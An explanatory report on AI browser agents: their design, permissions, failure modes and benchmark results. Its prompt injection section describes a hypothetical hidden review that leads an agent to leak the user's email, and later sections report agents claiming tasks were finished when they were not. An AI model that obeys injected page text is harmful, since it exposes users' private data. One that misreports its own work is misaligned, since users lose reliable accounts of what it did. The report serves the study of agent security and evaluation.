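# Security and Reliability of AI Browser Agents: What Tests and Attacks Have Shown

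## Browser agents and the ways they can fail

A browser agent is an AI system that operates a web browser for a user. The user types an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent opens pages, clicks, fills in forms and sometimes pays, often in accounts where the user is already logged in. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity offer browser agents, and most of the products on the market date from 2025 or 2026.

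A browser agent combines a browser with a large language model, a program that is trained on huge amounts of text (and usually images) and responds in text. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) examined eight commercial agents and found that they all used Chrome, Firefox, or Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based. A modern browser has many millions of lines of code, so agent developers modify an existing one or run extra software alongside it. This extra software, called the harness, passes the page's contents to the model and the model's decisions back to the page.

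### How an agent works through a task

Suppose a user has booked a hotel room for the nights of 12 and 13 March and asks the agent to move the stay one day later, as long as the price does not rise. The harness passes this request to the model with a description of the open page, which in this case is the hotel's list of bookings.

That description can be a screenshot, the page's underlying code, or an accessibility tree, which is an outline of the page's buttons, links and text fields that browsers also supply to screen readers for blind users. Many agents combine them. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), the model receives at each step the page's address, an accessibility tree in which every button and field has its own identifier, a screenshot, the task and the agent's previous action.

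The model replies with an action, which in the hotel task might be to click element 42, the "Change dates" button. An agent that works from screenshots alone has to give the coordinates of a point on the screen instead. The harness performs the click, the page opens a calendar, and the harness takes a new observation. The model picks 13 March for arrival and 15 March for departure, compares the new price with the old one, presses the save button, and gets a confirmation page in the next observation. Then it stops and writes a short report to the user.

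Comparing prices depends on what the agent keeps from earlier steps. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) calls this record the interaction history, which includes the user's instructions, the agent's observations and its responses. Harnesses trim this history. In *WebFovea*, Han (2026) describes an agent built for a competition on live websites that keeps all its earlier written reasoning but only the five most recent screenshots. If the model saw a price ten steps ago and never wrote it down, the agent no longer has it.

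The form of observation also affects how to read a test score. *ComponentBench* (2026) gives agents the same tasks under four regimes: a screenshot with an accessibility tree, a screenshot with numbered marks on the clickable elements, a bare screenshot, and Browser Use, an open-source agent framework with a richer set of tools. A step is one action in the first three regimes but can include up to four in Browser Use, where a budget of 20 steps therefore allows up to 80 actions. Two agents with the same model and step budget may therefore have had quite different chances to finish.

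Han divides each pass through the loop into four stages. The harness must parse the model's reply as the intended action, the action must take effect on the page, the harness must report the result accurately, and the next observation must contain what the model needs. A fault at any stage can look like bad reasoning by the model. If the date change succeeds but the harness reports that nothing happened, even a model that reasons correctly will try again, and may move the booking a second time.

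### What the products can reach

Some companies sell the agent as a separate browser. Perplexity's Comet is the main example as of December 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas was another until its retirement, which OpenAI set for August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*. Comet is meant to replace the user's everyday browser, so it holds the sessions the user is logged in to. A security assessment from United Nations University notes that Comet acts with the user's authentication, so a website or an employer's system records its actions as the user's. According to TechSpot, passwords and card numbers stay in a protected store on the device and never go to Perplexity's servers. This protects the password, but an agent in a logged-in session doesn't need it. Browsing history is also saved, and the central question in a class action is whether Comet's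 history-access setting works, as Chen (2026) reported on 30 November in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*. Since September, users have also needed paid credits to have Comet control the browser, according to Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*.

An extension adds the agent to a browser that the user already has. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists three permissions that the user must grant. They let Claude, Anthropic's model, read the text of pages; click, type and take screenshots; and open, close and switch tabs. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes a similar add-on for sites where the user has already signed in. Chrome's installation prompt for it may include permission to read and change all data on all websites and the browsing history on all the user's signed-in devices.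 OpenAI's software narrows this access by asking the user before the agent uses each new site and each time it tries to use the history. The agent thus has much wider technical access than it normally uses, and the limits come from safeguards, the protections that a developer adds around a model.

Google builds an agent called auto browse into Chrome. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent works across the user's open tabs, can draw on connected services such as Google Workspace, and can have Google's password manager sign in to a site without showing the password to Gemini, the underlying model. McNeal (2026) reported in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that Google extended the feature to AI Plus subscribers in the United States and India in early December 2026. Microsoft has Copilot Mode in its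 Edge browser, cited in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on securing agentic browsing. Not every "AI browser" is a browser agent. Ukani and colleagues left Dia out of their study because, at the time, it answered questions about pages but did not operate them.

The remaining products put a browser inside a chat application. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser that runs on the user's computer but keeps its logins, autofill and saved passwords separate from the user's Chrome profile. Anthropic's Claude desktop app also has a built-in browser. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on a remote machine and can continue after the user switches off the computer. It cannot use the tabs, history, saved passwords or existing logins on the user's device, but once the user signs in to a website through the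 cloud browser, that login persists for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

Payment rules differ more than the product forms do. Suppose the new dates cost 30 euros more and the user accepts. OpenAI designs its cloud browser to ask for confirmation before it commits a booking or a payment. Google's agent may hand the tab back for the user to complete the transaction. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits purchases, whatever the user has permitted. If the change is free, a Claude user's protection depends on the mode. In one mode, Claude asks before each action. In another, the default in its newer side panel, an automatic safety review checks each action. In the third, nothing checks the actions. A test of Claude in Chrome therefore needs to state the mode, and a test of Comet needs to state the version. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed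 agents, describes Comet as proceeding on its own once a task begins, while TechRadar's *Perplexity upgrades Comet to multitask across your tabs* reports an update that makes it ask permission before acting in the browser.

### What can go wrong with the booking

The simplest failure is a crash or a hang, in which the browser closes or a page never finishes loading, and the task is left undone. Testers count these failures differently. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, the researchers retried each failed task up to ten times to reduce such faults, and scored any remaining crashes and time-outs as failures. Their task success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly under the test's grading rule, therefore reflects both the model and the software around it. Excluding the crashed runs would raise the same agent's rate.

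Slowness is a less serious failure. It arises because each step requires a new reply from the model. In December 2025, the programmer Simon Willison timed Claude in Chrome on a real problem, finding a forgotten setting in the control panel of Cloudflare, a web-hosting service. The agent succeeded in one minute and 45 seconds, he reported in *8 posts tagged "browser-agents"*. That is quick for finding a forgotten setting but may be too slow for booking a hotel's last free room. An agent that repeats itself can also use up all the steps it is allowed.

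A wrong action can give the user something they didn't ask for, such as a stay in April instead of March, or a cancelled booking. The model may have misread the page, but the harness can also be at fault. Han found that an early version of WebFovea placed every click at three quarters of its intended coordinates, because the model saw a shrunken copy of the screen. On 24 development tasks, the early version completed 8 and the corrected version completed 20. The corrected version also included other changes, but Han attributes most of the gain to fixing the clicks.

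An agent may report that it has moved a hotel booking when the site is still waiting for a final confirmation. Google's help page lists such false completion reports among the mistakes that auto browse can make. They are worse than open failures in one respect because the user has no reason to check the booking until the night of arrival. Their frequency seems to depend on how the agent observes the page. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) sorted 3,037 failed runs of nine agents. Among agents that read the page as text, 75% of failures were errors of belief, and these agents usually stopped with the task unfinished. Two of the three agents that worked only from the screen failed mainly by repeating an action that had no effect.

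The site may also block the agent. OpenAI warns that a website can block its cloud browser even when the same site works in the user's own browser. Some sites require visitors to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated visitors out. The booking then remains unchanged even if the model made no mistake. A block can also lead to a further failure. After encountering a CAPTCHA, an early version of Han's agent answered the question from memory as if it had read the page.

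In all these cases the agent is still working on the user's task, whereas a hijacked agent follows instructions in someone else's text on the page instead.

### Prompt injection and the same-origin policy

Prompt injection is text or images in a page, email or document that an agent wrongly obeys as instructions. A guest review on the hotel's website, for example, might contain instructions, perhaps invisible to a human reader, for AI agents to fetch the latest message from the user's email and enter it on another website. An agent that follows them leaks private mail, though the user only asked for new dates. It may still change the booking correctly and report success.

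Willison explains that the weakness arises because the model receives the user's instructions and the page's content as a single stream of text, with no reliable marker to distinguish them. Anthropic's permissions guide forbids Claude from following instructions it finds in emails or web content, but the company also warns that the chance of a successful attack is not zero. Whether any developer can reduce it to zero is disputed.

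A page can mislead an agent without any injection. If a hotel's booking form has breakfast already ticked and the agent leaves it ticked when the user didn't ask for it, bad design has led the agent to make a mistake. The distinction matters when counting failures, because an injection has an attacker with a goal, and testers can check whether the attacker achieved it.

Browsers have long defended against hostile websites with the same-origin policy, which stops code from one website from reading or controlling another's content. (An origin is the combination of a connection type, such as HTTPS, a host name and a port number.) If the user has the hotel's site open in one tab and an email account in another, a script on the hotel's page cannot read the email. The agent can read both tabs, however, and its interaction history may contain text from both. In the guest review example, the agent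 rather than the hotel's page opens the email, using the user's own login, and carries the contents across. The browser would allow the user to take each of these steps.

Testers measure such attacks by their attack success rate, the share that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. Willison quotes an early example in which Anthropic ran 123 test cases against its Chrome extension in August 2025, with the agent set to act without asking. The rate was 23.6% without added safeguards and 11.2% with them.

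An attack's success rate can be measured per attempt or per scenario, and the two figures can differ widely. If testers make ten attempts in each of ten scenarios, and exactly one attempt succeeds in each of five scenarios and none in the other five, the per-attempt rate is 5% but the per-scenario rate is 50%. The per-attempt rate suits a user who encounters a single attack, while the per-scenario rate is closer to the risk for a user who is attacked repeatedly. An adaptive attacker, who revises the attack after seeing how the agent responds, is also usually harder to stop than a fixed list of old attacks.

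### Who runs the tests

University researchers and their co-authors publish much of the evidence, and they generally describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them. Ukani and colleagues released their test websites and data, and told the developers about each vulnerability at least 90 days before publication. They reported 30 privacy vulnerabilities, with at least one in every product. Academic careers reward striking results like this, but to keep the count fair, the team left out any risk that a user would also run with the underlying browser alone. Other researchers, such as Han, measure agents they built themselves, which makes an outside check valuable. In Han's case, the competition's organisers ran the final test on 100 hidden tasks and returned only a total score.

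Security firms have a commercial reason to find holes, since they sell protection or win clients through publicity. Rival developers can have an even more direct one. Brave, a browser company, published prompt injection attacks on Comet while it was developing its own agentic feature, as Willison notes. A working attack is valid whoever found it, but commercial interests can influence which products get tested, so a product with no published attacks may have had fewer people looking for them.

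Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute don't sell browsers, and they focus on public safety. But they often depend on developers for access to unreleased models and may not publish everything they learn. Independent reviewers try finished products on everyday tasks, which few formal tests do, but they typically try only a handful and run each one once. They can also have strong prior opinions. Willison had called agentic browser extensions "fatally flawed" months before the successful Cloudflare search, but still reported the success.

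Developers know their own systems best and can run attacks at a larger scale than outsiders can, but they also decide which results to publish and have a product to sell. Anthropic says that before release it had outside security experts try to sneak dangerous actions past its automatic review. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection, but it found no safety evaluation of Perplexity's Comet agent itself and no third-party testing.

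## Task tests on controlled websites

To compare agents on the same task, testers often use a controlled site, which is a copied, simulated or fixed website that they can inspect after each attempt and return to its starting state. This is difficult on a real website. If one agent changes the dates of a real hotel booking, the next agent starts with the new dates and possibly a different price, and the hotel has a record of a change that nobody wanted.

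### How a controlled test works

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) is one of the newest benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems). It has 300 tasks on 20 web applications modelled on services such as Slack, Google Flights and Airbnb. Each application runs in a container, a sealed package of software and data under the testers' control. The test software restores the original data before every task, so a file that one agent deletes is back for the next. Older tests did not always do this. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a computer-use agent, reports that changes left over from earlier runs can affect later results in WebArena, the predecessor of WebArena-Pro.

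The agent starts logged in, with a written task. In one WebArena-Pro task, it has to find the fastest one-way economy flight from New York to Los Angeles on 15 June 2026, with prices in US dollars. If several flights tie, it must choose the first one the site lists after sorting by speed. Few real users would add this tie-break rule, but without it several answers could be right, and a program would have trouble marking them.

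The agent then works until it declares the task finished or reaches a limit on its steps. For *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), Gan, He and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks with limits of 15 and 25 actions. The extra actions made little difference. Human reviewers found that the agent, when given a memory aid, completed 58 tasks under the shorter limit and 57 under the longer one. Common causes of failure in the best set-up included scrolling back and forth and answering too early, and a higher limit does not fix either problem.

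Finally, a program grades the result. For tasks that end in an answer, it may look for an exact text, a required or forbidden phrase, a number or a list. These checks take little computing power and give the same result every time, which is why *TimeWarp* (2026), another web-agent benchmark, uses them for nearly all its tasks. For tasks that change something on the site, the program can inspect the site's stored data.

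In one WebArena-Pro task, the agent has to read a project's chat history and create a file recording that a client meeting has moved to next Thursday. The graders check that the agent opened the chat, that the file exists and that its content is right. The run succeeds only if it meets every criterion. When simple checks can't settle a criterion, a language model judges it from the record of the run.

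Graders also make mistakes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five web and desktop tests had scored as failures, and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In most of these cases, the agent had done the task but the program rejected the result. In the rest, the task was impossible, such as reporting the battery level of a machine without a battery. The error rate depended on the grader. Five of the 23 WebArena failures were really successes, but the reviewers found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures from WorkArena, which tests agents in the business software ServiceNow and grades them by checking database records.

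Gan and colleagues found a similar gap in their own runs, where human review raised GPT-5.5's success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Graders may also pass runs that should fail, but neither audit could measure how often because both teams reviewed only runs recorded as failures.

### Early scores on WebArena and REAL

WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted sites that include a shop, a discussion forum, a software-development platform and a map. In its original results, an agent using GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks and people completed 78.24%, according to *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026). The highest score on the leaderboard kept by Steel.dev, a company that provides browsers for AI agents, is now 74.3%, which the agent WebTactix reached in February 2026 with the model DeepSeek-V3.2. That score leaves out 13 tasks, and counting them as failures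 would lower it to 73.2%.

In *REAL* (2025), Garg, Caples and colleagues built replicas of 11 popular websites, including Airbnb, Amazon and Gmail, and wrote 112 tasks for them. In one, the agent has to book the place where the user last stayed in London, if it is rated at least 4.5 stars, and message the landlord about the earlier visit. The researchers kept all prices, dates and availability constant. When the agent finishes, a program compares the site's stored data before and after the run to check that every expected change was made.

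Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best early score on REAL, 41.07%. A later table from Stanford AIMS Lab lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 75%, but it also lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, at 41% and 72%. Since both entries nominally use the same model, the gap between them probably comes from the harness or from which tasks each entry covers, and better models can't account for all of the rise in scores since 2025.

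*Web$hell* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares harnesses more cleanly by giving one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, four different interfaces to WebArena-Verified, a version of WebArena with more reliable grading. The model completed 26.4% of tasks with an interface built around cleaned-up page text, and 67.9% with the researchers' own interface, which lists each page's controls and their labels and reports what changed after each action. Because scores depend on the harness as well as the model, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, treats the WebArena scores above 70% as results of the two together.

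### Office work from screenshots alone

*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026) began as an attempt by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, to build a new benchmark. The company published its findings instead because the top models had already reached the benchmark's ceiling.

The test has 52 main tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Each gives the model a short brief and some files in a real OneDrive folder. The applications are Microsoft's, so the testers control the files but not the website. The model sees only screenshots, with no accessibility tree, document text or direct access to the files, and must work by clicking, typing and scrolling. Most tasks allow 120 turns, plus 50 more if the model must deliver a second file, and each task has a two-hour limit.

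A program checks the saved files item by item, without using AI, and gives partial credit. In a sample task, the model has to fill in a missing total in a spreadsheet, and the program checks that the cell contains 200 and that the other cells have not changed. A score of 98% means that the model earned 98% of the available credit on average, so it may have completed fewer than 98% of the tasks without a mistake.

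OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Most of the points they lost were on two tasks, Memorial Cards and Music Charts, in which the model has to follow a drawn line. These tasks account for all of Opus's losses, over 90% of Astra's, and over 80% of Terra's and Sol's. Without them, all four models would score between 99.5% and 100%, so the ranking of the top four is little evidence of which is better at office work in general. The testers tried to make the tasks harder, for example by removing shortcuts and by revising tasks until a model failed, but they found no fair tasks that separated the top models by their use of the browser.

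Misreading the screen was the main cause of lost points, accounting for between 48% and 100% of the losses of each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited. Terra, Opus, Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon lost nothing to errors in clicking, typing or saving. A model that reads 86 as 36, for instance, can type the wrong number into the right cell and save the file properly. Trying again often doesn't help, since for four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong in every attempt.

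The models rarely reported these errors. Their instructions were to finish once they believed the work was complete. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 (87%) still reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation, though some of these may have lost very little. The models were not necessarily hiding their errors, since a model that misreads a number may have no sign that anything is wrong. Either way, an agent that is usually right can give the user a spreadsheet that looks finished but contains a wrong figure.

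Artificial Analysis compares speeds by dividing the amount of text a model writes per task by its writing speed, which does not give the actual duration of the runs. By this measure, a task takes 1.5 minutes for Sol and Astra, 1.9 for Terra, 3.8 for GPT-6 Luna, 7.8 for Opus, 10.4 for Haiku and 60.4 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Opus takes about five times as long as Astra for the same score.

The browser adds much of the cost. When the testers ran the same tasks without one, giving the models tools to run code and view images, the top models scored two to three points higher. An attempt by Terra cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser, while one by Opus cost $0.94 and $2.90. The gap was wider on 25 longer banking tasks, which had a median of ten source files and allowed 350 to 900 turns. Code tools cut the cost of those tasks by about 80% for Terra and 90% for Luna. Someone who can give an agent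 the files has little reason to make it click through Excel, but for tasks like booking a hotel, there is often no alternative to the web page.

### Realism, repeatability and scale

Yuan and colleagues argue that test designers have had to give up at least one of realism, repeatability and scale. Live websites are realistic, but they change, and nearly half the original tasks in Mind2Web, a collection based on real sites, went out of date within two years. Controlled sites stay the same, but they usually lack the pop-ups, cookie notices and slow connections of the real web. People also have to build most tests by hand. TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, took about 3,000 hours of work for 175 tasks.

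WebForge uses four AI agents to create test tasks and their websites. The first plans a task, the second builds a small website for it, and the third adds pop-up advertisements, cookie notices and delays. The fourth tries the planned solution in a real browser and rejects the task if the solution doesn't work within 50 steps. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed. Each is a self-contained website that a tester can open from a file, so every agent tested meets the same pages and disruptions.

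The best model tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, completed 75.9% of these tasks. Its rate fell from 86.4% at the easiest of three levels to 58.0% at the hardest. Shopping and other consumer transactions were one of the two hardest areas, where the models completed an average of 48.3% of tasks. Such transactions involve filling a cart, entering an address, applying a coupon and checking out, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and current ones would probably do better.

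WebForge largely solves the problem of scale, and its tests are repeatable. Its realism is harder to judge because the pages are static and invented by an AI system, and they include only the disturbances its designers thought of. The final check also removes tasks that an AI agent could not complete even when given the solution, which may exclude some of the awkward pages on which agents fail on the real web. The researchers tested the pipeline with parts removed, but they measured how many tasks passed the final check, not how much a pop-up or a delay lowers an agent's score.

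### Which tests are near their ceiling

Artificial Analysis considers other public browser benchmarks nearly saturated for the leading models as well. Published scores on controlled sites are more mixed. The table includes a WorkArena result listed in *WebChallenger* (2026), a paper on a web agent.

| Test | High published score | Model or agent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | 98% (partial credit) | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Opus 5.5 | Artificial Analysis |
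| WorkArena, level 1 | 79.1% | GPT-5 | *WebChallenger* |
| WebForge | 75.9% | Gemini 3 Pro | Yuan and colleagues |
| REAL | about 75% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stanford AIMS Lab |
| WebArena | 74.3% | WebTactix with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Steel.dev |
| WebArena-Verified | 67.9% | Web$hell with GPT-5.6 Luna | Kim and colleagues |
| WebArena-Pro | 62.3% | Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5; Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol | Kerboua and colleagues |

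Only the office tasks clearly leave agents little room to improve. The WorkArena, WebForge, REAL and WebArena scores come from models that newer ones have replaced, so they may understate what agents can do now. WebArena may also be closer to its limit than the 74.3% score suggests. People scored only about four points higher, and *Surfer 2* corrected 71 tasks with faulty labels, some of which could have caused a correct agent to be marked wrong.

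Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 98% and 97% on the office tasks, but both completed only 62.3% of the tasks in WebArena-Pro, so the lower scores there can't be explained by old models. WebArena-Pro's scoring is stricter, since a run that fails one criterion gets no credit. Its tasks are also more varied, with 96 of the 300 requiring the agent to work across two or more applications and 79 depending on audio or video. The harnesses differ as well. The two sets of results are compatible, but they show that a model's score on one set of tasks reveals little about how it will do on another.

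### What a near-perfect score leaves out

The office results are strong evidence that the leading models can find the right control in a screenshot, click it precisely, enter a value and save the work, over dozens of steps. Early agents often failed at this, but operating the interface is no longer the main obstacle for the best current models in familiar software.

Controlled sites leave out much of what makes booking a hotel difficult. The last room doesn't sell out while the agent compares prices, and the page layout doesn't change from one day to the next. REAL deliberately excludes CAPTCHAs, so an agent that real airline sites would block can still book a flight there. Scores can be far lower on live sites. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported a headline figure of 33% for ClawBench, a test on real websites, in *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (2026),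 though ClawBench's tasks also differ from those on controlled sites.

A high score also doesn't mean that the agent followed the rules. ST-WebAgentBench adds safety rules to WebArena tasks, and Yuan and colleagues report that the success rate on it fell from 24.3% to 15.0% when only runs that respected the rules counted. Those agents were weaker, but a grader that checks only the final state can miss violations by any agent. Testers could plant hostile instructions in a controlled site as easily as other content, but ordinary task tests are not designed to measure how agents respond to them. If a spreadsheet contained hidden text telling the agent to send a copy to a stranger, an agent that obeyed and then filled in the correct total would still receive full marks.

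## Task tests on live websites

Testers usually can't inspect a live site's stored data, so a person or a language model has to judge each run from screenshots, a list of the agent's actions and sometimes its final answer. The correct result, such as a hotel price, can also change from day to day. Researchers have therefore reported very different success rates for the same agent.

### The dispute over WebVoyager

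WebVoyager, a benchmark from 2024, has 643 tasks on 15 websites, including Amazon, Booking.com and Google Flights. OpenAI reported a success rate of 87% on it for Operator, a browser agent from 2025. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) checked every task by hand, revised the test and measured a success rate of 68.6% for Operator on the new version. All five researchers have ties to Emergence AI, which developed a competing agent, but they published their tasks and grading tool.

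Many of the original tasks were ambiguous. One told the agent to "book" a highly rated hotel near the Louvre when the goal was only to find one. The tasks also didn't require the agent to stay on the starting website, so an agent that couldn't find a vegetarian lasagna on a recipe site could search elsewhere. The revised version names the site and counts a result from anywhere else as a failure. More than 75 tasks had fixed dates, many of which had passed. Testers moved them forward by different amounts, which changes the difficulty because some calendars need a click for every month. About 15% of the tasks were easy and often asked for well-known facts, such as the men's 100-metre world record, which a model may know without opening a page.

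Graders could also disagree about what a task required. If the task is to search for the latest preprints about quantum computing, one grader may accept a run once the agent has searched, while another may expect it to name a paper. The revised test includes written criteria for each task, and two researchers review each run. They agreed 95.9% of the time.

Akkil and colleagues did not measure how much each change contributed to the gap of 18.4 percentage points. Some of the gap comes from harder tasks, because the team replaced easy questions with ones that need more steps. OpenAI had also removed an unstated number of tasks and did not explain how it graded the rest. CAPTCHAs probably explain little of the gap, since the revised rules let a person solve them. The rules also allow another try after a website outage. Operator's success rate ranged from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com.

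Other developers had also changed the tasks or the grading. Browser Use, the company behind the open-source framework of the same name, reported 89% after leaving out 55 tasks as impossible, although many were merely difficult. It also reviewed by hand only the runs that its automatic grader had not passed, so its corrections could only raise the score. Another company, Skyvern, changed a search for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find.

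### Online-Mind2Web and its graders

A year earlier, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) had shown in *An Illusion of Progress?* how easy WebVoyager was. They built a simple agent that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51 of 100 sampled tasks. They then assembled Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 websites, and the same agent solved only 22% of a sample. One task is to find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month.

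At least two people graded every run of six agents. Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four, including Browser Use, completed between 28.0% and 30.7%. More than half of Operator's errors involved filters or sorting, such as setting the wrong price range.

Companies now report much higher scores. Müller, in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, gives 97% for the newest agent from Browser Use, where he is chief executive, and 93% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Independent results are lower but older. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a paper from a Princeton evaluation project, describes runs of 2025 models with two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser Use. The best result on the project's *Online Mind2Web* page is 42.33%, for GPT-5 with SeeAct. The same model scored 32.00% with the Browser Use harness. The project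 has paused its updates, so it has no independent results for the models that companies score highest.

Better models and changes to the harness each account for some of the rise from 61% to 97%, but Browser Use also changed the grader. The harness changes let the agent write code to extract data from pages, which Müller calls the biggest improvement, and added what he describes as the "stealthiest" browser infrastructure.

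Xue and colleagues built an automatic grader called WebJudge. It lists a task's key requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots and decides whether the run succeeded. It ignores the agent's final answer, because agents often report things there that never happened. OSU NLP, the research group that maintains the test, still tells users to leave that answer out. Müller objects that an agent may now collect thousands of items with code, and a grader that relies on screenshots treats them as invented. Browser Use therefore built its own grader and adjusted it to match human graders.

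The objection is reasonable, since a screenshot can't confirm data that never appeared on the screen. But Browser Use improved its agent in an automated loop that relied on this same grader, so the agent could also have gained from the grader's mistakes. The company kept some tasks out of the loop to guard against this, and it published its results and the grader's verdicts for others to check. Müller points out that OpenAI published neither its grader nor task-level results for the 93%.

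The choice of grader can change a score by more than the gap between leading products. In the study by Xue and colleagues, the same Operator runs scored 58.3% when WebJudge used OpenAI's o4-mini and 71.8% when it used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Steel.dev lists the agent Navigator at 78.7% with human graders and 64.7% with WebJudge, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use at 69.0% and 57.3%. Browser Use and OpenAI each used their own grading, so the four-point gap between their scores is not evidence that one agent is better.

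### Orders, bookings and applications

Most live tests ask agents to find information, because real purchases would cost money and bother the shops. In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a way to test tasks that go beyond finding information. Their 153 tasks cover 144 platforms and require the agent to order food, book an appointment, apply for a job or submit some other form.

A person first completes each task while the software records the session. The testers identify the network request that would make the action final, such as the message that places an order, and note its address and required fields. When an agent does the task, the software lets all browser traffic through until that request appears, then saves the request's contents and blocks it. For a hotel booking, the agent would see real rooms and prices and enter the guest's details, but the hotel would never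 receive the reservation. In the human runs, the software intercepted the final request in all 153 tasks and never blocked ordinary navigation.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades each run by comparing it with the human one. The agent passes if its final request has the right contents, or if something stops it at a permitted end point after it has done all the earlier steps. At least 104 of the 215 passes across the eight models tested came from runs that never sent a final request, since the software intercepted one in only 111 runs. The score therefore measures how often an agent gets to the end of a task, which is a looser standard than counting correct orders.

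Even so, the scores were low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best with 33.3%, followed by the Chinese models Qwen 3.5 with 26.1% and GLM-5 with 24.2%. Sonnet was thus grading itself, but human reviewers agreed with 93% of the verdicts and gave it a slightly higher score, 34.6%. Sonnet completed about 62% of the 16 shopping tasks and none of the eight job applications. Every model failed the same 68 of the 153 tasks.

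GPT-5.4 scored only 6.5%, but that score is weak evidence of how well it can use a website. In at least half of its runs, the browser sent no web requests, and 85 runs ended because the agent quit. All eight models used the same harness, OpenClaw, and GPT-5.4 may have worked badly with it.

Agents often stopped just before the last click. Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet's failures and found that in seven, it did nearly everything but never pressed the submit button. On a cosmetics site, it chose a cleanser and a serum, went to the checkout and stopped while typing the street address. Eight failures involved defences against automated visitors, five involved logging in or signing up, and four involved the wrong product.

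One of the wrong-product cases also shows a weakness of grading against a human run. The agent was asked to order a Big Mac and a 20-piece box of McNuggets, and it put both in the basket. The grader marked the single box as wrong, apparently because the human tester had ordered two boxes of ten. The run still deserved to fail, because although the agent reported that both items were correct, its checkout request lacked the number identifying the basket, so it never placed a valid order.

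These results date from early 2026. In late May, a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, still listed 33.3% as the top score. The eight models did not include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, and the score may well understate what those two can do. TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard adds 130 newer tasks on 63 platforms and ranks agents by how often their final request matches the expected form. A language model then checks the contents. This rule is stricter than the original because an agent must send the request to get any credit.

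### Longer tasks and finished work

Many errands involve several websites. For *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) recruited 248 people in the United States and Britain to label tasks in their own browsing histories, then combined related tasks into longer ones. In one, a Canadian living in the United States wants to visit Japan, and the agent has to look up passport renewal, visa rules and travel warnings and compare insurance. The test has 200 tasks, with instructions that average 272 words. GPT-5.4 wrote 80 of the 109 hardest tasks from examples, and people reviewed them, so those 80 are less directly based on what people do online.

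Each task has about six requirements, and a language model checks them one at a time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, met 68.9% of the requirements in an average task and met every requirement in 44.5% of tasks. When Jang and colleagues used the Online-Mind2Web method, which gives one verdict on the whole run, the model's success rate was 37.0%. The 44.5% figure is the most useful for someone who wants the whole errand done. On 120 runs that people also graded, checking each requirement matched the human graders' overall verdict 92.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the Online-Mind2Web method.

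Opus completed 97.8% of the easy tasks but only 11.0% of the hard ones. It often kept researching and never wrote the document the user had asked for, and it reached the limit of 100 steps on 39% of tasks. It completed many more tasks with a limit of 200 steps, but even 100 steps took about 30 minutes and cost $2.50. In several runs, GPT-5.4 wrote a detailed and correct plan but stopped after a few steps. Neither model could handle tasks with 10 to 30 similar parts, such as planning a trip to every Major League Baseball stadium, where both got stuck collecting schedules and never reached flights or hotels.

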